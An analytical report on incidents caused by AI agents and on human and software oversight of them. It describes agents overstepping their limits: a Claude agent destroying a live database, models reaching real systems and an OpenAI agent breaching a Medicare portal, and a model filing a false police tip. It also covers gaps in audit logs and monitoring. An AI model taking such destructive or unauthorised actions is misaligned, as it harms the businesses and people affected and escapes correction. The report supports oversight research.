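In July 2026, a developer connected Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 to the live Supabase database of a personal website and let the agent run commands and fix problems with the database's structure and content by itself. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that the agent destroyed the database within about ten minutes. The Russian-language report relies on the developer's own Reddit post, which may have some details wrong.

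The agent was using Prisma, a tool that keeps a database's structure in step with an application's code. Programmers record each change to the structure in a file called a migration. To work out what those files add up to, Prisma can replay them in a "shadow database", a scratch database that it empties first. The agent ran a command of this form, simplified here:

```text
prisma migrate diff ... --shadow-database-url <address of the live database>
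```

It had given Prisma the live database to use as its scratch database. Prisma emptied the database and began rebuilding its structure from an outdated folder of migrations. The reset affected all 22 tables, which held users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared completely because the old migrations didn't include them.

Review failed here too, because the agent could run the command without asking. But an approval prompt might not have helped. To a programmer, "diff" suggests a harmless comparison, and the only sign of danger was the address after the last option. To refuse the command, the developer would have had to recognise that address and know what Prisma does to a shadow database.

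The agent soon reported the damage and said it was to blame, so the developer didn't have to discover the loss from a broken website. The developer recovered most of the information from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild parts of the site and refill the database. The agent's interface was no more powerful than that of the developer, who could have typed the same command and made the same mistake.

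### A television series that an agent may not have deleted

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished second series of a reality show, *The Challenge Sverige*, about a month before its premiere. The production company, Mastiff, had supposedly "let an AI agent into the server". The story spread quickly in English, through articles such as Landymore (2026), *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*.

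The broadcaster, TV4, denied that AI had deleted the series. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4's investigation found human error and no involvement of AI. The edit was unrecoverable because a backup had failed. The raw footage survived, so the editors could re-edit the series, but TV4 had to move the premiere into 2027.

Correction therefore failed, regardless of who deleted the series. The claim that an agent did it comes from Aftonbladet's sources, and the denial comes from TV4's description of its own investigation. Nobody has reported the agent's task or permissions, so its interface can't be compared with an editor's. A log entry showing which account deleted the files could help establish who was responsible, but none has been published. Until better evidence appears, the case shouldn't count as an accident caused by an agent.

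Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* states in its first sentence that an agent deleted months of work, and mentions TV4's contrary finding further down. Someone compiling a list of incidents from headlines could easily include the case.

### How long mistakes stayed undetected

PocketOS noticed the deletion within minutes because its service stopped working. AI companies have also disclosed actions by their own agents that caused no failures their staff would notice, and these actions took much longer to discover.

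In one test, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, labelled as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators.

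The agent used a public form that anyone can fill in, so its interface was no more powerful than an ordinary visitor's. Review failed because nothing stopped the agent before it submitted the form. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of unintended action, one of which is Claude submitting sensitive forms when it shouldn't have. Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal real-world impact, but readers can't check this because it left out the organisations' names and some details to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

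In a more serious set of incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet, so they could reach more than the people running the tests believed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such incidents, including one that a first search had missed.

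An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of the breach about three months later, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) in Information Age.

| Event | When it happened | When it came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | Anthropic told the police on 7 October | 81 days |
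| Fourth security-test incident | January 2026 | Anthropic found it in August | About 7 months |
| Medicare portal breach | June 2026 | The government learned of it in September | About 3 months |

CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* gives the date the police heard about the tip. The delays aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic's seven months is the time it took to discover the incident, while the other two figures are the time it took the affected organisation to learn of it. In those two cases, the AI company may have known earlier.

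Anthropic keeps transcripts of what its models do, so a record of the January incident existed all along. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts for this kind of problem, but the search, which relied on an agent, overlooked a set of transcripts. Staff found that set only while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. This found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A person reading one flagged transcript a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need about 77 years to finish, so Anthropic had to use one model to check the work of others. Its first attempt at doing so had missed something.

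### Cyera's 188 cases

The largest collection of accidents involving agents comes from Cyera, a company that sells data security products. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) gathered 7,246 publicly reported AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. Their sources included two public incident trackers, the security press, AI safety research and reports from people who work with agents. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and group the records, then reviewed the results by hand. They verified 344 cases as relevant to businesses. In 188 of those, an AI system directly harmed a company's live systems with no attacker involved.

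They divide the cases into 59 of weak or evaded access controls, 22 of exposed data and 137 of "real-world damage". The next table breaks down the last group. It gives two sets of figures because the published chart doesn't match the accompanying text. The percentages are based on the figures in that text.

| Kind of damage | Cases in the text | Share of the 137 | Cases in the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
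| Deleted data or code | 65 | 47% | 69 |
| Disrupted services | 30 | 22% | 30 |
| Hidden corruption of data or results | 23 | 17% | 29 |
| Lost or wasted money | 19 | 14% | 10 |

The three main categories add up to 218, not 188. Some cases may belong to more than one category, or the categories may include some of the other verified cases. Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the difference, so it isn't safe to turn the counts into shares of the 188.

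Their most useful finding for oversight is that in almost all of the 65 deletions, a coding agent had access to a command line or a code repository, with no confirmation step for destructive commands. In one, a user reported that Claude Code had deleted large parts of a Windows drive after running unattended for about 40 minutes. These are failures of review, but most don't seem to involve an agent with a more powerful interface than a skilled person has, because the developers could normally have used the same commands themselves.

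Speed matters more in some of the financial cases. One agent got stuck in a loop and made 2.3 million API calls over a weekend, or about 13 a second for 48 hours. Nobody could do that by hand, though a faulty script could. A spending limit would have stopped the agent sooner than a person checking on Monday morning.

Some of the cases look doubtful. An earlier version of the article attributes a $47,000 bill to each of three runaway agents, including the one with 2.3 million calls. The identical amounts suggest that the collection may include one story more than once. That version also states that PocketOS permanently lost recent data, although Railway had recovered it a month earlier. The service disruptions include robotaxis that stopped and stranded their passengers, which has little to do with agents in business software. One of the data exposures was a publicly accessible database of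 a retailer's chatbot records, which could be an ordinary storage mistake.

Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, and a sharp rise from December. They link the rise to companies adopting coding agents that can work unattended. That is plausible, but they don't estimate how much companies' use of these agents grew. If use grew tenfold while accidents grew fivefold, the average task would have become safer. Journalists and developers may also have started reporting accidents they would previously have ignored.

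Cyera recommends several controls, starting with approval for irreversible actions, and says they "would have prevented most of the 344 cases". Cyera sells such controls and made this judgement after the fact. Halamish and Tokarev didn't test the controls on working agents, or count the accidents that happened because someone approved a bad command.

### What public incident databases count

One of Cyera's sources was the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms linked to AI. In 2025 it had 1,140 incidents, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. That is fewer than Cyera's 7,246 raw records. It is far more than the 188 cases Cyera selected, mainly because the database covers all kinds of AI. In a classification hosted by MIT, a language model attributed about half of the database's incidents to systems that generate video,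 voice or images.

The database therefore gives a very different impression of where AI causes harm. In MIT's classification, fraud and targeted manipulation made up a growing share of incidents from 2021 to 2025, while the share caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell. An accidental deletion would probably belong in the second category. That category's share could have fallen simply because fake videos multiplied, even if such accidents became no rarer.

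How these databases collect cases also affects their totals. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* warns that the AI Incident Database probably undercounts because it relies on public media reports. Its editors also keep adding incidents to past years, so the count for a recent year can be too low. The OECD's tracker is mostly automated and was adding about 330 incident reports a month in 2025. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all news about AI, but that share doesn't measure incidents relative to the amount of work AI systems do.

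Even the number of deletions depends on what counts as a documented case. Channel Dive, a trade news site, refers to "at least nine" cases since the previous year of agents wiping data or destroying live systems. Cyera lists 65 deletions over a longer period, and some of its examples are complaints that users posted on a software forum. Channel Dive's count may miss real accidents, and Cyera's probably includes some user reports that nobody has independently checked.

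### Missing comparisons

Neither Cyera nor the public databases count the tasks that agents finished without trouble, and they leave out similar mistakes by people and conventional software. Suppose agents at a group of companies delete live data 50 times in 10 million tasks, and employees do so 200 times in 80 million. The agents' rate is one in 200,000, twice the employees' rate of one in 400,000. If the employees had made those 200 deletions in only 20 million tasks, their rate would be one in 100,000, twice the agents' rate. A collection of agent accidents would contain the same 50 cases in both scenarios, so it couldn't show which group was riskier.

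Such a collection would omit an AWS accident from October 2025, two months before the Kiro outage, when a 15-hour failure disrupted Snapchat, Venmo and other services. Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget. The damage was far greater than in the Kiro case, but no AI agent caused it. Amazon has said that it saw no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. It is one of the few companies with enough records to make that comparison, but its public statement on the outage includes no figures.

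Surveys, unlike incident databases, include organisations where nothing went wrong. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, 47% of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an AI agent in the past year. They reported that detection and response took hours or days. "Security incident" can cover much more than an agent's own mistake, and a company running thousands of agents counts the same as one running three. Still, the result suggests most incidents never reach a public database.

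The missing incidents probably differ from the published ones. A deleted database stops a business and makes a good story, whereas an agent that enters invented figures in a few hundred records may go unnoticed. Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that their collection favours public and dramatic incidents and almost certainly undercounts those that leave no trace. Cyera's customers also told them that companies keep some cases quiet. Deletions may therefore be the most common kind of damage in the collection but not in practice.

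People who report accidents have different interests, which bias the evidence in different directions. A security company can benefit from a high count of incidents, and a cloud provider from a low one. A developer who gave an agent unlimited access may prefer to write about the agent's mistake than about the decision to grant that access.

Halamish and Tokarev sorted their cases by the damage done, not by the interface the agent used, so their collection can't show whether agents with APIs or command lines cause more losses than agents that work through the same screens as employees.

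## Technical tests: do approvals and records work?

An accident happens only once, so a case report can't show whether the software would have obeyed a refusal. Researchers can run the same task twice, approving the action once and refusing it once, and then check the data to see what happened. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this kind on language models, the software that runs them, and published business workflows. Other researchers have tested whether agents leave good enough records to reconstruct their actions.

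### Two duties that follow from a decision

Deng and colleagues hold that an agent must stop work a person refuses and finish work a person approves. An agent that carries out a refused action has failed even if it then reverses it. The duty to finish approved work is limited to a set number of turns, and an action counts only if it is still approved, is still possible and still meets any conditions the person attached.

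If a test checked only that an agent doesn't carry out refused actions, an agent that did nothing would pass. In one comparison, a program that never acted carried out none of 100 refused actions and none of 100 approved ones, while a program that always acted carried out all 200.

To track the second duty, the researchers subtract completed actions from approved ones:

```text
pending work = actions approved in the latest decision − actions already completed
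```

Suppose a shop's agent proposes to cancel a customer's order for a lamp, cancel another for a desk and change the delivery address for a chair. The customer approves the lamp cancellation and the address change but refuses the desk cancellation.

| Moment | Approved | Completed | Pending | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer decides | Lamp, address | None | Lamp, address | Desk |
| The agent cancels the lamp | Lamp, address | Lamp | Address | Desk |
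| The customer withdraws the address change | Lamp | Lamp | None | Desk, address |

If the agent stopped after the second row, it would do nothing forbidden but would leave approved work unfinished. If it changed the address after the third row, it would be relying on an approval that no longer applied. Software therefore has to keep the latest decision, not just a record that the customer once said yes.

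### Models: seven approvals left unfinished

The first test used a simulated online shop from τ-bench, a public benchmark for customer-service agents. Three models each handled 100 situations twice, once with an approval and once with a refusal. The researchers checked the shop's data instead of trusting the agent's final message.

| Model | Approvals finished | Refused actions carried out |
|---|---|---|
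| GPT-6.1-Sol | 96 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

In five of the seven unfinished cases, the model asked for confirmation again. GPT-6.1-Sol, for example, cancelled the first of two approved orders and then asked again about the second. In the other two cases, one model confused the address on a customer's profile with the address on an order, and another lost track of an approved exchange as the conversation continued. Asking again was sometimes reasonable. In one exchange, the model disclosed a price difference before asking again, and the customer's agreement to the swap didn't necessarily include paying more.

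In the two-order case, the chat would have looked normal. It contained the customer's approval, one completed cancellation and a polite question. A customer who approved both cancellations and closed the window would have assumed both orders had been cancelled.

The models also obeyed all 72 refusals when the researchers added urgent shipping deadlines or left an older, broader approval in the conversation. Replit's agent had broken a general instruction to freeze changes, whereas these newer models were responding to a refusal of one specific action. For each model, zero failures in 100 attempts is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3.7%.

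In a larger set of 3,300 runs with approvals only, the models left 68 (about 2%) unfinished. Restating the exact approved action helped GPT-6.1-Sol finish all 150 runs, up from 142 on the same tasks. Claude Haiku 5.5 still left six of 150 unfinished with that wording, so the researchers don't present it as a general fix.

### Frameworks: a saved approval without the action

The code around a model, called a harness, runs the model's commands. It also pauses the agent while a person decides on a proposed action, stores the decision and resumes the work. Developers often build the harness with a ready-made framework. Deng and colleagues kept the model's proposals and the person's decisions fixed so they could trace a missing action to the framework.

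CrewAI, one such framework, stopped all 672 refused actions but failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions after a pause. The failures occurred in workflows with several branches, some of which had to wait for others. When CrewAI resumed, it still had the approval and the customer's data, but it had lost its record that the approved step still had to run. After the researchers fixed this fault, CrewAI completed all 672 approved actions.

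In CrewAI, the approval was saved correctly and the customer's data was intact. The only sign of trouble was that the approved change hadn't happened. The figure of one half isn't the failure rate ordinary users should expect, because the 672 runs repeated 42 proposals under different conditions.

Google's Agent Development Kit lost approvals in a different way. The researchers gave it three tasks, each with two order cancellations to approve. When both approvals came back in one reply, the framework carried out only one of the two cancellations in each task, with all three models. When the approvals came back separately, it carried out both. A person would have seen two requests and two approvals in either case.

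A third framework, Agno, carried out actions that it should have stopped. In four tests, a person approved a bank transfer on condition that a reserve stayed in the account. Another payment then used part of the balance, but Agno sent the transfer anyway. In four more tests, the person withdrew one transfer and approved another, and Agno sent the withdrawn transfer before it processed the new message. The same thing happened with all three models. The person's new instruction was in the conversation, but the old approval was still active in the software.

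The researchers also ran saved proposals through two other frameworks, OpenAI's Agents SDK and LangGraph, and found no lost approvals in the comparable runs, so these faults aren't inevitable. They tested particular versions, so later releases of CrewAI, Agno or Google's kit may behave differently.

### Workflows that ignored Reject

The last test covered n8n, a program in which people automate tasks by connecting boxes on a diagram. Deng and colleagues started with 5,606 public workflows and selected 100 that seemed to have a clear approval step. They removed those that didn't finish, didn't work when approved or didn't allow a fair comparison, which left 59. When a person chose Reject, 55 of these workflows stopped the protected action and 4 carried it out.

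Three of the four had an approval step but never checked the answer. One sent a reply to a customer, one queued a video for production and one published a social media post. In simplified form, the last one and its repair look like this:

```text
Faulty:    ask a person → publish the post

Repaired:  ask a person → if Approve, publish the post
                          if Reject, stop
```

The fourth workflow did check the answer and followed the branch for rejections, but that branch set the item's status to "Approved". The researchers fixed it by changing that word to "Pending".

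Neither fault was visible on the approval screen. The person could press Reject, and the workflow would accept the answer. An administrator who inspected the diagram would also have found an approval step in the right place. All four workflows passed an automatic check that such a step existed. A company that only confirms that its agents have "a human in the loop" could miss the same fault.

All of these tests used simulated data or intercepted the final action before it reached a real service. A script made the decisions, whereas a person might have noticed a strange reply and followed it up. Deng and colleagues also chose situations where they expected trouble, so their results show how approvals can fail but not how often they do in companies. Retail tasks are also relatively easy to score, because an order is either cancelled or it isn't. An agent with approval to "clean up" a customer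 database would be harder to score.

### Five questions about one database change

The approval tests worked because the researchers could compare each decision with the data. A company investigating a real change has to rely on whatever it recorded. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five properties that a record needs before an auditor can reach a sound conclusion.

Suppose a sales manager asks an agent to raise a customer's credit limit from $5,000 to $50,000. The company's rules require the finance department to approve any limit above $20,000. The database log contains one line, under an account that several programs share:

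```text
09:14:07  crm_app  UPDATE customers SET credit_limit = 50000 WHERE id = 4182
```

| Property | Auditor's question | What the line shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The time, the customer and the new limit | The old limit |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Nothing | Any earlier attempts, refusals or approvals |
| Policy checkability | Did it follow the rules? | That the limit needed approval | Whether finance gave it |
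| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The shared account | The manager, the agent and the instruction |
| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Nothing | Protection against later editing |

The third question has no yes-or-no answer. Nian and colleagues prove that if a record format has no field for a fact that a rule depends on, adding entries can't show whether anyone broke the rule. The company could log a million credit changes in this format and still not know which ones finance had approved. A law that requires logs without specifying their contents, as the EU's AI Act mostly does, allows this problem.

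They also distinguish how many actions a log records from how much detail it gives about each one. If an agent makes ten database queries and the log lists all ten but leaves out their text, coverage is complete but an auditor still can't reconstruct what the agent asked for. They define four levels of log integrity. At the lowest level, anyone with access can edit an entry unnoticed. The next prevents deletion and reordering. The third links each entry to the one before it with a digital fingerprint, so a change to an old entry breaks the chain. At the highest level, a digital signature lets an outsider check the record without trusting the company's system.

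### Detecting, enforcing and recovering

Companies can work on these properties at three points. Before they start using an agent, they can search its code for actions that leave no record (detect). While it runs, they can check and record each action as it happens (enforce). Afterwards, they can reconstruct events from whatever records survive (recover). In the credit limit case, a search might have found that the log had no field for approvals, and a check at run time could have held the change until finance agreed. An investigator couldn't have recovered the approval afterwards if nobody had recorded it.

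Nian and colleagues give measurements for each point, all from tools they built themselves:

- **Detect:** A scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, of which it rated 269 critical. These are weaknesses such as tools that accept unchecked input from a model. They suggest that the projects' records may be unreliable too, but the scan didn't measure the records directly.
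- **Enforce:** A program that checks each tool call before it runs blocked all 48 attacks in a test and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds and wrote signed records. It could identify the agent that made a call, but not always the full chain of people and agents behind it.
- **Recover:** A method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's writing matched 82% to 87% of text tokens to the right agent. In a harder test with all the agents' identifiers removed, it reached only 21% to 24%, though the alternatives managed 4% at most.

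The short delay is the most useful result for companies because it weakens the objection that checking and recording every action would slow agents down. The recovery method would be little help in tracing a change to the credit limit, since it identifies who wrote a passage of text, not who changed a database. Nian and colleagues also have not yet audited a working system from start to finish.

### Recordings without approvals or times

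*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites two findings as evidence that current records are poor. Replayed agent logs rarely contained approvals and never contained timestamps, and the best of three early methods found the step responsible for a failure in only 14.2% of cases. Both findings match the original studies, but they apply more narrowly than they may seem to.

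The first test comes from Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. They ran recordings from three public safety benchmarks through a program that checks rules about the order of events, such as "an irreversible action needs an earlier approval".

| Benchmark | Recordings | With an explicit approval | With timestamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 6,899 | 0 | 0 |
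| STAC | 483 | 6 | 0 |
| R-Judge | 571 | 2 | 0 |

These recordings come from safety tests. In AgentDojo, the user sends only one message, at the start, so they have no opportunity to approve anything. Kekatos and colleagues also examined 1,980 recordings from τ-bench, where the agent is supposed to ask before changing an order. In 52.5% of them, the user gave permission before the change. The lack of approvals is therefore partly due to how researchers designed the attack benchmarks, and it doesn't show that commercial audit logs have the same gap.

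The missing information made the rules much less useful. Without approvals to look for, the program had to flag every action of a risky type. It flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks in AgentDojo, but also 29.3% of the harmless runs. Reviewing that many false alarms could cause approval fatigue.

Giving the rule more context reduced false alarms. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the researchers changed the rule to flag only transfers to payees who hadn't appeared in the account's records. The share of harmless runs with a flag fell from 44% to 24%, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79% to 70%. An attacker could also plant text that looked like an account record, which made the first version of this rule miss 94% of the transfers it would otherwise have flagged. The researchers fixed this by accepting only information returned by a lookup the agent had actually made.

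They recommend recording twelve facts about each action, including the time, the approval, the source of the information, and the state of the data before and after. For the credit limit, the record would include the old value of $5,000.

### Finding the step that went wrong

The 14.2% figure comes from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The paper studies failure attribution, which means finding the step where a task went wrong. In an audit log, attribution instead means tracing an action to its source.

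Researchers collected 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents worked together, mostly to answer difficult questions. For each failure, three human experts looked for the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have led to success. This took them 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial answers. The researchers then asked language models to find the same mistakes. The best method for identifying which agent made the mistake was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best method for identifying the exact step was right in 14.2%.

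Scores have since risen. *DeFA*, by a different team (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), tested a method that maps which steps relied on information from earlier ones. The method found the exact step in up to 52.7% of the same 184 failures. The team also reran the three original methods with newer models and got between 14.7% and 37.5%, so part of the improvement comes from better models. On a newer collection with planted errors, the *DeFA* method reached 80.3%.

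*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that simply asking a model to find the mistake still works badly, and investigates whether models hold the right answer internally without expressing it. Even at the best score on the original failures, automatic diagnosis picks the wrong step almost half the time. A company can use it to choose where an investigator should look first, but shouldn't use it to decide who was at fault.

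Better records may help more than better analysis. Shah and Kathrotia built software that records each movement of information within an agent's system, such as when the system shortens a long conversation or saves something to memory. They ran 240 tasks and planted a fault in half of them. They could trace 16.7% of the faults to the right step using only a log of tool calls, and 98.3% using their full records. When they removed the information about where each piece of content came from, the figure dropped to 48.3%.

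Their result probably overstates what a company would achieve, because they designed both the faults and the records meant to reveal them. But it shows what a plain list of commands leaves out. If an agent deletes a customer because its software dropped the words "except active accounts" from a long conversation, the log of tool calls contains the deletion but not the lost instruction. The extra records were also small, at about 500 bytes each, and typically added a delay of less than a tenth of a millisecond.

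### Missing entries in Microsoft 365 Copilot

A commercial audit log can have gaps too. In August 2025, *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, from the security company Pistachio, described a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. Copilot sometimes gave a user information from a file without leaving a log entry that named the file. A dishonest employee could have used this fault to read files without leaving the usual trace. Pistachio's Zack Korman found the problem by chance while testing another product.

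Microsoft rated the fault "important" and fixed it that month. It told Korman that it wouldn't assign the fault a public tracking number, because customers didn't have to do anything, and that it had no plans to notify them. According to heise's *AI assistant*, another researcher had described the problem publicly in August 2024. Some customers may therefore have a year or more of incomplete logs, and the fix doesn't restore the missing entries.

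Microsoft appears to have fixed this specific fault. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) repeated the test a few days after Korman's report and found that the log listed the files. Microsoft says in its current documentation that the records include each file or email that Copilot accessed, whether it read or changed the item, and the identity of any agent involved. Customers must turn on paid logging to get records for AI applications from outside Microsoft, and Microsoft keeps those records for 180 days.

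Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, reports another gap in Copilot Studio, where companies build their own agents. In September 2025, Microsoft's log omitted four kinds of administrative change, including changes to an agent's sign-in requirements. Microsoft had fixed all four by October, when it also announced wider logging of agent management in its main administration centre, on by default (Microsoft, 2025). In later tests, Knowles found that two of the four were again missing from the log some or all of the time. Microsoft said in March 2026 that it couldn't reproduce the problem. Customers can check for such gaps by making a harmless change and looking for the log entry a day later.

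### Which failures depend on the interface

None of these studies compared how well approvals or records worked when an agent did the same task through an API and through a screen. But most of the approval failures happened before the agent's command reached any business software, which suggests they would happen with either interface. CrewAI would lose an approved step whether that step called an API or pressed a button on a form, and the faulty n8n workflows would ignore Reject either way. A narrower credential wouldn't have helped, because it would still have had to allow the action in case the person approved it.

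Most gaps in the records can occur whether an agent uses an API or the interface built for people. An agent that clicks through a form can leave a record that omits the approval or the original instruction, just as an agent that uses an API can. A label such as the one AWS adds to requests from its MCP servers would show which route a request took, but not why the manager wanted the change.

The Copilot fault depended more on how a file was opened. When employees open a file themselves, Microsoft records it as ordinary file access. When Copilot opens it for them, Microsoft uses a separate kind of entry, and the fault left the file's name out of that entry. But Copilot could read only what the signed-in user could read, so its interface differed from the employee's without being more powerful.

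A more powerful interface can still make these failures worse. Google's kit lost an approval only when two came back at the same time, which is more likely with an agent that proposes changes in batches than with an employee who saves one form at a time. If a framework runs a withdrawn action, the damage also depends on how much one command can change, since a script might change a security setting on 40 sites and a click on only one.

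The failures are also harder to notice when the result doesn't appear on a screen. Suppose an administrator approves an agent's request to remove a former assistant's access to an executive's calendar in Exchange Online, but the framework drops the approved step. The approval is on file, and the web console shows permissions only for the mailbox as a whole, so the administrator would have to check with PowerShell to find out that the former assistant can still read the calendar.

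## Studies of people who oversee agents

Even if software carries out every decision correctly, people still have to make good decisions. Researchers have used experiments, interviews and usage records to study how people do this. The participants were mostly programmers or employees of technology companies, and most could read the agent's code or watch it work on a screen. In that respect, their job was easier than that of a sales manager who has to approve a database command.

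### Checks that couldn't find the fault

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who knew some Python to write six short functions with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had a fault that made an automatic check fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the other two, it had a silent fault that the check didn't catch. Participants couldn't finish a task until the code passed the check, but they were warned in the instructions that the check covered only basic functionality.

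Participants readily spotted the faults that made the check fail, but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent faults (39%), which did not make it fail. They usually didn't realise they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 cases where a silent fault remained, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most of them had made an effort. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did something beyond running the required check, such as trying an example or asking the agent to look again. One of the tasks illustrates why this often didn't help. The function had to calculate a member's balance from approved, refunded and cancelled charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. With invented amounts, three possible tests would give these results:

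| Test | Correct balance | Agent's balance | Does it expose the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An approved charge of $50 | $50 | $50 | No |
| An approved charge of $50 and a cancelled charge of $20 | $50 | $50 | No |
| An approved charge of $50 and a refund of $50 | $0 | $50 | Yes |

Someone could run the first two tests all afternoon without learning anything about refunds. To catch the fault by testing, a participant had to suspect the refunds, run something like the third test, and recognise that $50 was the wrong answer. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got in each of the 71 cases:

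| Where the evaluation ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required check | 6 |
| Checked in general terms, for example by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible fault that wasn't there | 5 |
| Got a result that exposed the fault but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the fault | 28 |

In about four-fifths of the failures, participants therefore never had evidence of the fault, so closer attention to the results they did have wouldn't have helped.

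Visible activity was also a poor guide to who was evaluating the code. People who fixed a silent fault spent a larger share of the task without typing (62%, against 43% for those who didn't), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. They also took longer (10.8 minutes, against 5.8), though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Eye tracking and heart-rate measurements didn't reliably distinguish good oversight from bad.

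Programming skill helped participants fix the silent faults. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Success also varied by task, from 8% on the hardest to 75% on the easiest, so 39% isn't a general detection rate.

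Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They chose better what to check in the second half, though they didn't check more often. One participant said that failing a task they thought they had done well made them suspect a trap. Employees rarely find out so quickly about a mistake they missed.

A failed check also seemed to make people briefly more alert. They fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had done a task correctly in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the difference needs to be tested in a larger study.

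### How experienced developers save effort

Professional developers use some of the same shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, most of them with at least seven years of programming experience. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers described four kinds of oversight:

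- Before giving an agent a task, they set limits on it, for example by listing files it must never delete (a priori control).
- They then agreed a plan with the agent and divided the work into small pieces (co-planning).
- While the agent worked, they could watch its log and interrupt it (real-time monitoring).
- Afterwards, they tested and corrected the result (post hoc review).

Participants rarely watched the agent at work. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the agent was given small tasks that it finished quickly. Intervening was also awkward. One developer found that an agent seldom got back on track after a correction, so it was better to stop the agent, rewrite the instruction and start again.

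Reviewing finished work took much more effort, and the developers had found ways to reduce it. Some treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, and some accepted code because it passed its tests. Many skimmed the output and looked closer only if something seemed odd. They tended to trust the agent when they didn't know the kind of work well. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

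Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which is reasonable because reading everything an agent writes can take longer than doing the work oneself. Some developers also checked more carefully when the stakes were higher. One let agents "run wild" on prototypes, while another read every line of code that other people's systems would depend on.

The interviews can't measure how many mistakes each shortcut lets through, but the Python experiment gives some evidence about relying on passing tests. All 43 unresolved silent faults were in code that had passed a check. Overseers who trust the plan would miss errors in carrying it out, such as merging the wrong pair of customer records.

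### More information, similar accuracy

If people tend to check the wrong things, a better display might direct them to the right ones. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried this with Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser and shows its plan, each action and screenshots. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, and eight people took part in both of the first two.

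The first study used the existing display. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct total. In another task, a participant believed the agent's record that it had put three items in an online shopping cart, when the browser had added only two.

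Participants found the full record repetitive and tiring to read, so the researchers designed three summaries. In the second study, people used the summaries to judge answers the agent had already given. The table covers only the tasks where the agent was wrong.

| Summary | What it emphasised | Correct judgements | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The order of the agent's steps | 39% | 7.1 minutes |
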